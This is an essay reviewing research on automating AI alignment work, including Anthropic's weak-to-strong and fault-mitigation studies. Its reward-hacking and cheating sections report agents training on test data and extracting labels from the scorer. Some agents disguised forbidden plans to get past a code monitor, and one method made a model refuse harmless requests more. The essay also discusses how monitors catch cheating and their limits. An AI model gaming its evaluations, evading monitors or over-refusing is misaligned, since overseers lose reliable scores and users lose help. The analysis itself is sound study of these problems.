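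The other way to improve the result is to use better agents. If half of the proposals were sound, 69% of those accepted would be sound even with the reviewer who accepts 40% of unsound work. In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, Joshua Clymer (2025) proposes training agents by having people grade how they respond to evidence and whether they notice important uncertainties, rather than whether their conclusions are right. The graders would use questions on which they have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment. They would need to recognise careful reasoning, which is a much more common skill than expertise in alignment.

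Clymer admits that this won't work if the agents are seriously misaligned, because they might reason carefully only while people are grading them. Developers would have to rule that out first, so his proposal still depends on someone being able to check for hidden aims.

### Can experiments replace the reviewer?

If an AI agent invents a new training method, people could train a model with it and measure whether the model behaves better, rather than trying to follow the agent's reasoning. *Automation collapse*, a 2024 post from what is now the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that people would still have to do the safety assurance, and that this would be much the same work as for a method people had invented.

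The post compares three arrangements. In the first, people write the safety method and AI fills in the details, for example by explaining each part of a neural network under a procedure that people designed. In the second, agents invent the methods and people judge them only by the results of experiments. In the third, agents still invent the methods, but people also check the agents' reasoning.

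The argument is that people who judge by results alone need some reason to believe that the experiments would expose an unsafe method. They could work out afterwards why the agent's method produces safe models, but then they are checking the agent's reasoning. Or they could have good reason in advance to trust the whole arrangement, including the agent, its environment and the tests. But then they have designed a safety method and let AI fill in the details, which is the "collapse" in the title.

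Such an arrangement would need a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use, including why the tests would catch an unsafe result. It would face the same difficulties as a method that people wrote. Each step an agent takes might look safe even if the whole sequence is unsafe. A model might detect a flaw without being able to demonstrate it, and the people judging the results might make systematic errors that the agent could exploit.

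Agents have already shown why the results need this sort of backing. *ImportAI 449* (Clark, 2026) describes a benchmark on which AI agents train other language models. Some agents loaded the benchmark's test data and trained on it. Others wrote test questions into their training data and disguised them as synthetic examples. Someone who read only the scores couldn't have distinguished this from progress. Catching it requires reading the scripts and knowing that a model shouldn't train on its test, which any beginner in machine learning knows, but catching subtler tricks would take more expertise.

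Anthropic's automated researchers are judged almost entirely on results. Their best method also did well in a separate behavioural audit and on a model 4.5 times larger. These are good tests of whether the method reduces the faults the agents worked on, but they can't by themselves show that the method would keep a much more capable successor safe. Someone also has to argue that the successor will resemble the tested models in the ways that matter.

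If *Automation collapse* is right, automation will shift specialists from inventing methods to working out what the tests prove, and adding more agents won't speed up that work. The post recommends writing the safety case before starting and, if the case is convincing, asking whether it would also support a simpler arrangement, such as training one model to provoke bad behaviour in another. Simpler arrangements are easier to analyse and can work with weaker models, which are less likely to be dangerous.

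The argument shows that people need a reason to trust the tests, but that reason may be simple. One commenter on the post conceded that the reasoning doesn't rule out cases where the required argument is trivial. If a fault is well understood and easy to measure, a paragraph may be enough. People may also be able to reuse a safety case. If it covers a type of agent, environment and test, thousands of experiments could rely on it, and the human work wouldn't grow with the number of experiments. According to the post, this is possible, and a collapsed arrangement might still make research much faster. But reuse becomes a problem when agents try something that the safety case doesn't cover, which is also when their work is likely to be most valuable.

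Agents could write the safety case too, but people would have to check it. Suppose an agent reports that a model misbehaved in a honeypot, a situation built to tempt it into doing something wrong. The agent may have reworded a harmless prompt thousands of times until one version happened to make the model misbehave. That would show that the model is easy to manipulate, which is a fault, but it would be poor evidence that the model is misaligned in ordinary use. To tell these two faults apart, a reviewer has to know how the agent built the test and what would make it realistic.

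### Which work each argument covers

Christiano and Leike are most convincing about work whose results people can test or prove. This includes formal proofs, most code from an author with no reason to sabotage it, fixes for faults that people can already measure, and reports that a particular model has a specific flaw. A competent engineer could check much of this work even if they couldn't have come up with any of it.

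Wentworth is most convincing about deciding what to ask for, judging whether a measure or definition captures what people care about, and assessing claims that nothing is wrong. These tasks require the reviewer to know most of what the researcher knows, though perhaps to spend much less time. The same is true of assessing safety cases, at least when the system is new. AI assistance might reduce how much the reviewer has to know, as Leike expects, but that needs to be tested.

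Many projects contain both kinds of work. An engineer can confirm that an agent's new method halves a sycophancy score, but interpreting the lower score takes a good understanding of sycophancy. Wentworth's argument suggests that a developer without someone who has that understanding could produce a great deal of code and still not know whether to release the model, but it gives no reason to have that person write the training code.

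## Can AI agents outperform researchers on a measurable alignment problem?

In April 2026, Anthropic published a test of Leike's plan on a problem with a clear score, so a reviewer needs little expertise to compare results. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that nine AI agents reached 0.97 on a scale where 1 is a complete solution. Two of the paper's authors had earlier spent a week on the same problem and scored 0.23.

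### Learning from a weaker teacher

The problem was weak-to-strong supervision. A small, weak model labels a set of examples, for instance by picking the better of two chatbot replies, and gets many of them wrong. A stronger model then trains on those labels. If it learns to reproduce them exactly, it repeats the mistakes and ends up no better than the weak model. But the strong model may already have learned more about what makes a good reply from its initial training on text. The researcher's job is to find a training method that uses this knowledge without relying on labels known to be correct.

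Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, explains why this matters for alignment. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong model for future systems much smarter than people. People may have to train such systems on questions they often get wrong, so they would need methods that work with faulty labels.

The experiment differs from supervising a smarter AI in an important way, because the researchers had the correct labels and used them to score each method. People supervising a smarter AI wouldn't have the right answers, so they couldn't use scores to find out which method had worked.

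The score was performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher picks the better reply 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A method that gets the student to 75% recovers 15 of the 20 missing points, so its PGR is 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a negative PGR means it is worse. In this example, the authors' PGR of 0.23 would give a student accuracy of 64.6%, and the agents' 0.97 would give 79.4%.

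### Nine agents and two researchers

The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with about half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with about four billion. Both openly available models are tiny by current standards, which kept each training run under two hours. The gap between them was substantial, but the teacher still did better than chance.

Wen and colleagues prepared three datasets. In the first, a model chooses the better of two chat replies. In the other two, it judges whether a maths solution or a piece of code is correct. Each dataset had one test from the same sources as the training data and another from different or harder ones. The agents developed their methods on the chat data. Wen and colleagues kept maths and code for later tests because agents had found several ways to do well on them without learning anything from the teacher.

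Each agent was a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 with its own isolated workspace. It could post findings to a shared forum, download the other agents' code, and send predictions to a remote scorer that returned a PGR. The authors removed the correct labels from the workspaces but set no limit on how many scores the agents could request. The agents received the authors' code for the known methods and chose how to proceed.

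The two human researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods: training on the teacher's labels, training only on the labels the teacher was confident about, eliciting answers from the strong model without labels, and training the strong model to write critiques that help the teacher judge. The best method reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five further days, or 800 hours of combined work. This cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or about $22 per agent-hour.

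### What the agents found

The five methods that the authors describe in detail scored between 0.62 and 0.93, so even the weakest easily beat the human baseline. One of them, which scored 0.78, treats the teacher as a witness who is more reliable on some questions than on others. It works like this:

1. Ask the strong model, before any training, which of two replies is better. Repeat the question with different wordings and with the replies in the opposite order, and record how strongly the model leans each time.
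2. For each pair of replies, note how confident the teacher was, whether the strong model's leaning stayed stable, and whether the two models agreed.
3. Estimate how often the teacher errs on pairs like this one. Without correct answers, the method looks for the error rates that would best explain the labels the teacher actually gave.
4. Combine the teacher's label with the strong model's leaning to get a probability that each reply is the better one.
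5. Train the strong model on these probabilities. It should now make better predictions, so use them to estimate the teacher's errors again, and repeat the process once more.

Suppose the strong model gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher prefers B. If the teacher is right on 60% of such pairs, Bayes' rule still gives A a 61% chance. If the teacher is right on 80% of them, A's chance falls to 37% and the method picks B.

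A statistician would recognise most of these steps, and the authors found most of the methods simple and intuitive, though some worked in directions they had expected to fail. They also spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' solutions than they would have needed to devise them. This supports Leike's argument that checking takes less work than doing. It doesn't help answer Wentworth's question of how much the checker has to know, because the authors were specialists in this problem.

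### Different starting points

Each of the nine agents began with a different research direction that was short and deliberately vague. One was to use tools for looking inside the model, and another was to consider giving some training examples more weight than others. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, quotes a third, "combining weak-to-strong supervision and unsupervised elicitation". A second team of nine agents, which got no directions, improved more slowly and ended at almost triple the human baseline, or a little under 0.69.

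To measure how varied the ideas were, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort each one into one of eleven families, such as data filtering or self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They then calculated the entropy of the mix over time. The entropy would be 0 bits if all nine agents worked on the same family and about 3.2 bits if each worked on a different one. The agents without directions quickly concentrated on a few families, which Wen and colleagues call entropy collapse, while the agents with directions remained spread out.

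Each condition had only one team, whose members shared their findings, so luck could explain part of the difference. It's also unclear whether the agents benefited from the content of the directions or just from having different ones. In Anthropic's August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, starting agents from experienced researchers' ideas didn't improve the agents' results, which suggests the variety mattered more.

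In preliminary runs, more detailed instructions made the agents do worse. Having to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing stopped them from checking a doubtful assumption with little compute before committing to a full training run. They also did much worse when they started from a long list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. That list leaned heavily towards a few approaches such as self-training, so Claude might not have supplied enough variety if the researchers had let it choose the research directions.

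Clark says that people's only meaningful role in the research was setting the directions, but people also chose the problem and the models, built the datasets and the scorer, and decided which high scores to throw out. Those jobs probably took much more expertise than suggesting that an agent reweight its data.

### Do the methods work elsewhere?

The agents got their score of 0.97 on test data they had also used to choose between methods. If someone tries hundreds of methods and keeps the best one, its score is usually partly luck. The authors acknowledge that letting the agents score their methods an unlimited number of times essentially turned the test set into a validation set, the data researchers use to pick the best of many attempts.

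Repeated scoring doesn't necessarily make a result unreliable. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) tested this with agents doing other machine-learning research. One agent developed a training strategy and described it in 32 to 64 tokens (a few dozen words at most) to another agent that had no access to the validation data. The second agent could usually reproduce the result with little loss. Such a short description can hold very little information about quirks of the validation data, so the result must have come from the strategy itself. When the researchers pushed agents to exploit the validation data, the agents did so, but their advantage disappeared once another agent had to work from the short description.

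As a more direct check, Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to new data, the maths and code datasets. They adjusted the settings but not the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, about double the human baseline for code. The other scored 0.75 on maths but left the student worse than its teacher on code. It relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code than for maths.

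The authors also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems. The model scored 0.5 points higher on a test of chat preferences, which was within the noise. Its own preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. The authors suspect they elicited these preferences poorly, because they had the model name its choice in a single token without reasoning first.

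According to the technical post, the method that failed on a production model was the one described above, which scored 0.78. The 0.97 method may therefore never have been tried on a production model. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* makes this failure its main point and attributes it to the winning method, and Anthropic's summary also calls the failed method the agents' most effective. One failure with a lower-scoring method doesn't show that the agents' discoveries are useless for real products, but Anthropic hasn't reported a case in which one of them improved a real product.

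### Reward hacking

Some agents raised their scores without making progress on weak-to-strong supervision. On the maths data, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On the code data, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, or guessed from a program's style which model had written it and how reliable that model was. Others kept whichever random variation of a training run scored best, or extracted correct labels from the scorer. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified such hacks.

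None of the researchers had predicted these hacks, although they had tried hard to prevent cheating. For example, they had balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty so that a model couldn't guess a program's label from the difficulty of the task. When they patched the environment, agents found new ways around the patches. Limiting how often agents could get a score helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Tests on different or harder data didn't expose the shortcuts in maths and code, because the same patterns held in that data.

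Running a program to find out whether it works is normally sensible, but it counts as cheating here because the experiment studies learning from a poor teacher when nobody can check the answers. As with the agents that trained on their own test, a reviewer couldn't detect this from the score alone and also had to understand the purpose of the experiment.

### How good was the human baseline?

The contest favoured the agents. The two authors tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones and started with the authors' code. If the authors worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours in total, compared with the agents' 800. The authors were also testing their own system, so they had less reason to raise the baseline than an independent team trying to win. The 0.23 fairly measures how well existing methods perform after a week of tuning, but not what researchers could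 invent with the same time and freedom as the agents.

There is some evidence that people find the problem hard. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, studied weak-to-strong training with Qwen1.5 0.5B and Llama 3 8B on 21 language datasets. Its researchers tried several modifications, including new loss functions and methods that read the models' internal states, but most didn't help, and only one showed possible signs of consistent improvement. The models and data were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they make it less likely that the authors' low score was due only to a lack of effort.

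The agents' 0.97 is also the best result of a whole team, and an agent's best result can be far from its typical one. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark built from real AI research problems, agents averaged about 31 on one task, while the best of three runs scored 80. *When AI Designs AI* (2026) compared agents with the best human methods in 72 combinations of agent, task and reference material. The agents matched or beat the human result in ten, eight of them on GoEmotions, a task that involves recognising emotions in text.

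For someone looking for a better training method, the best run matters more than the average because they can discard the failures. This works only if the score is accurate enough to distinguish successes from failures. If the score is misleading, running more agents mostly produces more failures that look like successes.

No independent group appears to have published a replication by October 2026, although Anthropic released the code and data. On the existing evidence, the agents found methods that worked much better than known methods tuned for a week. The result of 0.94 on maths makes it hard to attribute this improvement to overfitting alone. It is still unclear whether the agents would outperform good researchers under equal conditions.

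### Evaluation as the bottleneck

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. People would spend their time finding measures, datasets and models that agents can optimise against without overfitting. The reward hacking in their own experiment supports this, since the agents got close to a perfect score in only five days but kept finding flaws in the setup. However, Wen and colleagues don't compare the time people spent on ideas with the time spent on evaluation, so their conclusion is more an informed impression than a result.

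The claim is also about problems that somebody has already made measurable. Bowkis and colleagues cite this experiment as an example of early automation, in which people still set the targets. Agents would invent new measures like PGR only at a later stage. A month earlier, Africa had put the bottleneck before execution, at the step of turning worries into precise questions. He recommends that funders stop paying for the capacity to implement ideas, and expects senior researchers with good judgement to become more valuable as execution gets cheaper.

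Leike hopes that progress on this problem will let agents take on fuzzier ones, using people's unreliable judgements as the weak labels. Anthropic gives the example of scoping a research project. But the agents found their methods with a scorer that had the correct answers, and fuzzy tasks have no such scorer. Developers would have to choose a method on measurable tasks and trust that it also works on fuzzy ones. In this experiment, just moving from chat to code halved the best method's PGR.

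### Taste and alien science

The authors also doubt that agents need research taste, if taste means picking directions that turn out to work. They suggest that trying many different ideas might do just as well. A crude idea can work better than an elegant one, and the agents succeeded in directions that the authors would have dismissed. If specialists are often wrong about what will fail, it makes less sense to let them rule out ideas in advance.

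This depends on trials being quick and needing little compute. The agents could try another idea on small models within hours and get a score immediately. If each trial took weeks on thousands of chips, they would need to be good at picking which ideas to try. The experiment also tested only one kind of research taste, choosing an approach to a fixed problem. The researchers had already decided that weak-to-strong supervision was worth 800 hours of work, and the results don't show that an agent would have chosen as well.

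Trying huge numbers of ideas may eventually produce what the authors call "alien science", meaning results that people can't understand or verify. They already describe one of the discovered methods as alien. It keeps the half of the training examples whose teacher labels best fit which examples the strong model treats as similar, and it scored 0.75. The authors could still understand this method, but they expect agents to produce ideas that are much harder to check if developers reward only results. They suggest also training agents to make their work easy to understand. That may help, but it carries the risk Wentworth described of rewarding work for looking good.

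An idea can also be easy to follow while its execution contains a mistake no person would make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that builds a test for hidden aims and gives the file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model. A reviewer could understand the whole experiment and not think to check the file name.

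## Can AI agents correct misaligned models without expert guidance?

Much of a developer's alignment work is more ordinary than weak-to-strong supervision. It involves noticing a fault, such as a model flattering users or obeying instructions hidden in a web page, and training it out without making the model worse in other ways. Two studies from Anthropic's Fellows Program gave this job to agents in 2026. The second also asked experts to propose fixes for the same faults and tested whether agents did better when they started from an expert's idea.

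### Starting from one bad answer

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that starts from a single example of bad behaviour, such as a conversation in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user objected. The agent guesses what provoked the fault and tests the guess by writing similar conversations on other topics or with a different structure. For each variation, it writes 20 queries that should provoke the fault and 20 harmless counterparts, such as conversations in which the user is right to object. It checks which variations worked before writing more. It then trains the model on a mixture of these conversations and ordinary training data, adjusts the mixture after seeing the results, and tests the model on variations held out of training.

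On an established sycophancy test, where lower is better, A3 reduced the score of the small model Qwen-2.5-7B from 68% to 42%, with almost no change on two tests of general ability. When the researchers trained the same model on an older published dataset for reducing sycophancy, it became more sycophantic. A3 helped Llama-3.1-8B much less. Llama lost general ability so easily that the agent devoted 85% of the training mixture to preventing the loss, and the failure rate fell by just over two percentage points. Automating the tuning still helps, because settings don't always transfer between models. Those that worked for Qwen cut Llama's score on a knowledge test from 46% to 12%.

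People had already chosen the main training method A3 would use, so the agent only had to find good data and settings. In August, Anthropic published a study in which the agents also chose the method.

### Five agents and a leaderboard

The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The current version has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which fits the results better. The agents worked only on faults that people had already defined and could measure, and some fixes were much more complete than others.

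Each run dealt with one fault in one small open model of two to seven billion parameters. Four agents first surveyed the literature, describing each known method in enough detail for someone to reproduce it. Five research agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on the fault in parallel. Each would read the survey and the results so far, search the web, rank a few candidate methods and write up the top one as a short paper. It couldn't change the paper after seeing the result.

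Next, a monitor, also Opus 4.8, read the code. It rejected any method that used benchmark data or had a stronger model write the training examples. Without the second rule, Claude could have written good answers for the small model to copy, and the experiment would have tested Claude's own behaviour rather than its research. Another monitor checked that the paper described what the code did.

Each approved method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. A separate program scored the trained model and returned the results to the agent, which posted them with its code for all five agents to see. The agent then started a new session, with a file of notes on what it had already tried, and proposed another method. This cycle repeated until the scores stopped improving or 48 hours had passed.

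The table shows how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the best method closed for each fault.

| Fault | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
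| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request wrapped in an adversarial prompt | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given doesn't support | 40% |
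| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | 26% |

### Why one zero sinks a method

Each fault had three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, the scorer calculated the share of the safety headroom that a method closed. This works like PGR, except that the gap runs from the model's original score to a perfect one. If training raises a model from 0.60 to 0.90, the method has closed 0.30 of the missing 0.40, or 75%. The scorer then combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n shares. A method that closes 75%, 60% and 48% of the headroom on three benchmarks scores the cube root of 0.75 × 0.60 × 0.48, or 60%, which is close to the ordinary average of 61%.

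If a method fails on one benchmark and the third share falls to zero, the ordinary average is still 45%, but the geometric mean is zero. A method that makes a model less sycophantic about facts but not about essays therefore scores zero overall. Even a weak result on one benchmark lowers the score a lot. The best sycophancy method closed 68% of the headroom on one benchmark and 33% on another, but its overall score was only about a quarter.

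A method also scored zero if it made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. This rule is sensible for a fix that a developer might use, but it is hard on anyone who gets only one attempt. An agent whose method scored zero could look at the separate benchmark results, revise the method and submit again.

### Do the fixes carry over?

Each fault also had a held-out benchmark, which the agents never saw, that tested the same kind of failure in a different setting. For prompt injection, for example, the model had to use tools as an agent. On all ten faults, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on this held-out benchmark. The gains also held up when the researchers applied the selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

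A stricter check used Petri, an automated auditing tool in which the auditor invents new scenarios. Each conversation lasted one to five turns, and a judge rated the worst behaviour in it from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. The researchers had used the held-out benchmarks to choose which of the leading methods to audit, so Petri was the only test that had played no part in that choice. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every fault and conversation length.

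The improvement was much larger for prompt injection than for deception. In three-turn audits for prompt injection, the best method brought the score down from 8.7 to 2.1. That closes 86% of the distance to a perfect 1, slightly more than it closed on the benchmarks. For deception, the score fell only from 7.5 to about 5.7, which closes about 28% of the distance. The same method had closed 82% on the benchmarks. A developer who looked only at the benchmarks would have thought the model much more honest than the auditor found it.

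For these two faults, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from lower down the leaderboard. Methods in the middle of the leaderboard already achieved nearly all of the improvement. On deception, the median method scored 5.4 in the audit, no worse than the winner. Four methods for each of two faults is limited evidence, but it suggests that the later hours of the agents' search may have improved the benchmark scores more than they improved the model.

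Scores for following instructions also fell after the fixes on all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. These methods passed the check because the tests were small, so a drop usually had to exceed about 11 to 13 points to count as significant. The current version of the study says the methods "largely" preserve general ability, a qualification missing from the first version's abstract. Anthropic's summary for general readers still says that the fixes didn't degrade capabilities.

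### Twenty-eight researchers, one attempt each

To compare the agents with people, the study collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers through Surge AI, a company that supplies expert labour. Each researcher had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, and for 2.5 years on average, and had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They chose the fault they felt most confident about and had up to eight hours to propose a training method, including the data and the objective. They could use AI to search for papers and help with writing, but the concept had to be their own. A second expert reviewed each proposal. The 30 ideas covered seven of the ten faults.

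Chen and colleagues, rather than the researchers, implemented each idea, trained the model three times with different random seeds and scored the result the same way as the agents' methods. On all seven faults, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

For deception, the size of the agents' advantage over human researchers depends on which methods are compared. According to Anthropic, the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six researchers' ideas closed 20% on average. This compares the winners of long searches with typical first attempts. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal. Assuming the agents' figure is the 82% from the main run, the best human idea would have closed about 68% of the gap if Anthropic means 20 percent, or about 62% if it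 means 20 percentage points.

The best human idea for deception also closely resembled the agents' winning method. Both start by asking the model neutral questions to find out what it believes, then pressure it to say something else and train it to give its original answer. The researcher proposed concentrating on questions where the model gave in to the pressure. The agents' method planted a true or a false statement in otherwise identical prompts, so that the model had to learn to correct falsehoods instead of contradicting whatever the user planted. The researcher had also anticipated that danger and included controls for it. The researcher described the proposal's settings as "starting values to tune" but never got to tune them.

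The agents also had many more attempts to choose from. Their figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, while people supplied about four ideas per fault. If the quality of agents' and people's ideas followed the same bell curve, the best of four ideas would on average be about one standard deviation above the mean, and the best of 150 about 2.6. Real agents' ideas aren't independent, since they copy one another's code, but the number of attempts could still produce a clear win without any advantage in skill. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the winning margin is also due to luck in the scoring.

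On three of the seven faults, every human idea scored zero. An idea could score zero even if it improved several benchmarks but missed one, or made the model safer but failed the capability check. The lack of a second attempt matters most here, because the researchers might have repaired some of these ideas in an afternoon if they had seen the scores. The zeros also make the agents look faster. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to pass the human ideas across all seven faults, but 8.6 hours on the four where a human idea earned a positive score. That implies about three and a half hours on the other three, where they sometimes only needed a score above zero.

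Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison, and they call the human methods "one-shot" in the current abstract. They also note that researchers at leading AI companies might have had better ideas, with more time and stronger incentives. Still, the contest shows that when a model has a measurable fault, its developer can get a better fix from two days of agent work than from one day of thought by an experienced researcher. The agent work is also cheaper, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the GPU, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

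Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people then refine those methods. The study gives good evidence that agents can find promising methods. But nobody in it tried to refine an agent's method by hand, so it doesn't show that people could improve those methods.

### Does an expert's idea help the agents?

An expert who performs worse than the agents might still be useful to them. To test this, the researchers launched 30 new runs that each started from one of the human ideas, and compared them with 30 runs on the same faults in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents given a human idea had to implement it faithfully first and then build on it. They could add other techniques, and could abandon the idea after a fair trial if something else clearly worked better.

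Agents that started from a researcher's idea and agents that started from their own ended up with similar scores. This is the most direct evidence in the study that agents don't need expert guidance, at least on faults like these. It also suggests that the agents' lead over the researchers in the contest probably came more from testing and revision than from better first ideas.

But the agents without a human idea still drew on human expertise. Both groups had read the same survey of the literature, mostly written by people, and relied on it heavily. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a technique published in 2023. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, a standard way of training a model to favour one answer over another. In a separate test on sycophancy, taking away the survey reduced the headroom closed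 from 29% to 21%, although with only one run of each kind this could be chance. The experiment therefore shows that eight hours of an expert's thought added little to decades of published work by other experts.

The human ideas weren't noticeably more original than the agents', either. Three Claude models rated how far each idea departed from earlier work and how surprising it was. On the two faults where the researchers experimented with novelty, human ideas scored 36 and 41 out of 100, and the agents' winning methods scored 39 and 42. When the agents had to submit only surprising ideas, the winners' scores rose to 64 and 66. The more novel method did far better than the original winner in the audit for power seeking but worse in the one for sycophancy, where it barely improved on the untrained model. This is weak evidence that a simple filter can supply some of the originality that experts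 might be expected to contribute, though Claude may not be a good judge of what would surprise a researcher.

In the weak-to-strong experiment, by contrast, assigned directions helped. Both results can be true because the setups differed. Wen and colleagues gave their agents vague directions, which led them to try different approaches to a problem where the known methods worked poorly. In the 30 guided runs here, all five agents in a team received the same detailed idea, which couldn't make their approaches more varied, and the literature already contained good methods to build on. Chance may also partly explain the earlier result.

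A follow-up on jailbreaks tested variety more directly. Teams got no human idea, one idea to share, or five different ideas, with seven runs per condition. The teams with five ideas started with a wider range of methods, but this difference disappeared after about 20 attempts, and they did no better in the end. The teams without a human idea finished slightly ahead, but the gap was well within the noise. Variety may not matter much for faults with a well-known remedy, or it may have to last longer than it did here to help.

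### A weaker Claude corrects a stronger one

In most of the study, a powerful model corrected much smaller ones. Developers who want each generation of AI to align the next would need weaker models to correct stronger ones. The researchers therefore had Claude Sonnet 5 try to correct an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. This version had received some initial training on alignment data but not yet most of Anthropic's alignment training.

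Sonnet 5 had to reduce all ten faults at once, since fixing one can make another worse. It could write training data but couldn't invent training methods. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet's winning dataset had only about 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public data, while Tülu 3, an openly published training recipe, used about 300,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

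Anthropic describes this as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, which seems too high. Sonnet 5 spent its 60 hours improving its score on this audit, whereas Anthropic's training has to prepare a model for everything its users might do and correct faults outside the ten. The agent also had a head start from the earlier alignment training. Nobody tested whether the improvement would last through the long reinforcement learning that developers use to make models better at other tasks.

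Still, the target was close to a commercial model, so this test is more relevant than one on a model with two billion parameters. The result gives some reason to think that the first step of bootstrapping could work for faults people know how to audit. But the two models were almost equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI, so the test provides little evidence about what would happen if one were much more capable than the other.

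### Cheating

After each run, another monitor read the agents' records, including their written reasoning, for signs of cheating. Opus 4.8 then reviewed the suspicious cases and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, an agent had built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, an agent had tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor that approved the code. Some cases fell into more than one category.

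Only one of the 39 cheating attempts reached the top three on its leaderboard, by rerunning a method that already worked, and none became a method the study reports. This is better than in the weak-to-strong experiment, where the agents repeatedly found shortcuts that nobody had predicted. The stricter setup probably helped, since the agents never saw test examples and a monitor read their code before it ran. But the 2.4% figure includes only the cheating that one copy of Claude found in the work of others. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but a model that didn't reveal them would be harder to catch.

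People can't easily make up for this by reading the records themselves. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases at the organisation Arcadia Impact and reports that a single run produces a couple of hundred batches of jargon-heavy output. Researchers who looked through them often formed mistaken impressions. Some agents also cheated blatantly when told to raise a score, and it was hard to predict which runs would go wrong.

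### What people still supplied

The agents worked without expert guidance on the method, but experts had prepared nearly everything else. The experts chose the ten faults and a suitable model for each. They read about 25 examples and 25 model answers from every candidate benchmark to check that the labels were right and that the questions provoked the intended behaviour. Each agent also received a briefing that defined the fault, named the benchmarks and gave a one-line hint on how to improve each one. For hallucination, one hint was to answer using only what the passage states.

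The results depended heavily on the choice of benchmarks. When the researchers scored a team on just one prompt-injection benchmark, it closed 71% of the headroom there. On the two other benchmarks from the main run, its method closed 2% and −12%, the negative figure meaning that the model became easier to attack. Three teams working on jailbreaks also improved on the benchmark they were each scored on, but their winning methods made almost no difference on average to benchmarks they hadn't seen. The agents were as capable as before, but they failed to fix the fault because people had defined success too narrowly.

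The rules set by the researchers also mattered. In a longer experiment, twelve agents spent a week trying to make a 32-billion-parameter model safer in ten respects at once. The highest-scoring method reached 48, but it made the model refuse harmless requests more often, which the researchers had anticipated and forbidden. The best method that obeyed every rule scored 22. Of the 73 methods that broke a rule, 69 broke the one against refusing more harmless requests. Without that rule, the agents' best result would have been a model that was safer largely because it was less willing to help.

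Setting up such a test requires knowing how models fail and how a score can mislead. It doesn't necessarily take many people. A few researchers prepared benchmarks and rules that served more than a thousand experiments, and others can now reuse them. But each new fault needs its own preparation, and the agents have nothing to optimise until someone has noticed the fault and found a way to measure it.

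## How much human judgement do AI agents still need in open-ended research?

In Anthropic's experiments, a program could score every method the agents tried. Researchers often have no such score, so they have to decide what evidence would answer a question, whether a disappointing result means the idea is wrong or the experiment was too small, and when to give up and start again. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can make these decisions.

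Kirgis and colleagues ran what they call a shadow evaluation on two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet published. They gave each paper's central question to an agent, and the researchers who wrote the original paper reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer because the original was unpublished, and the reviewers had already spent months on the same question.

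### Personas and tables

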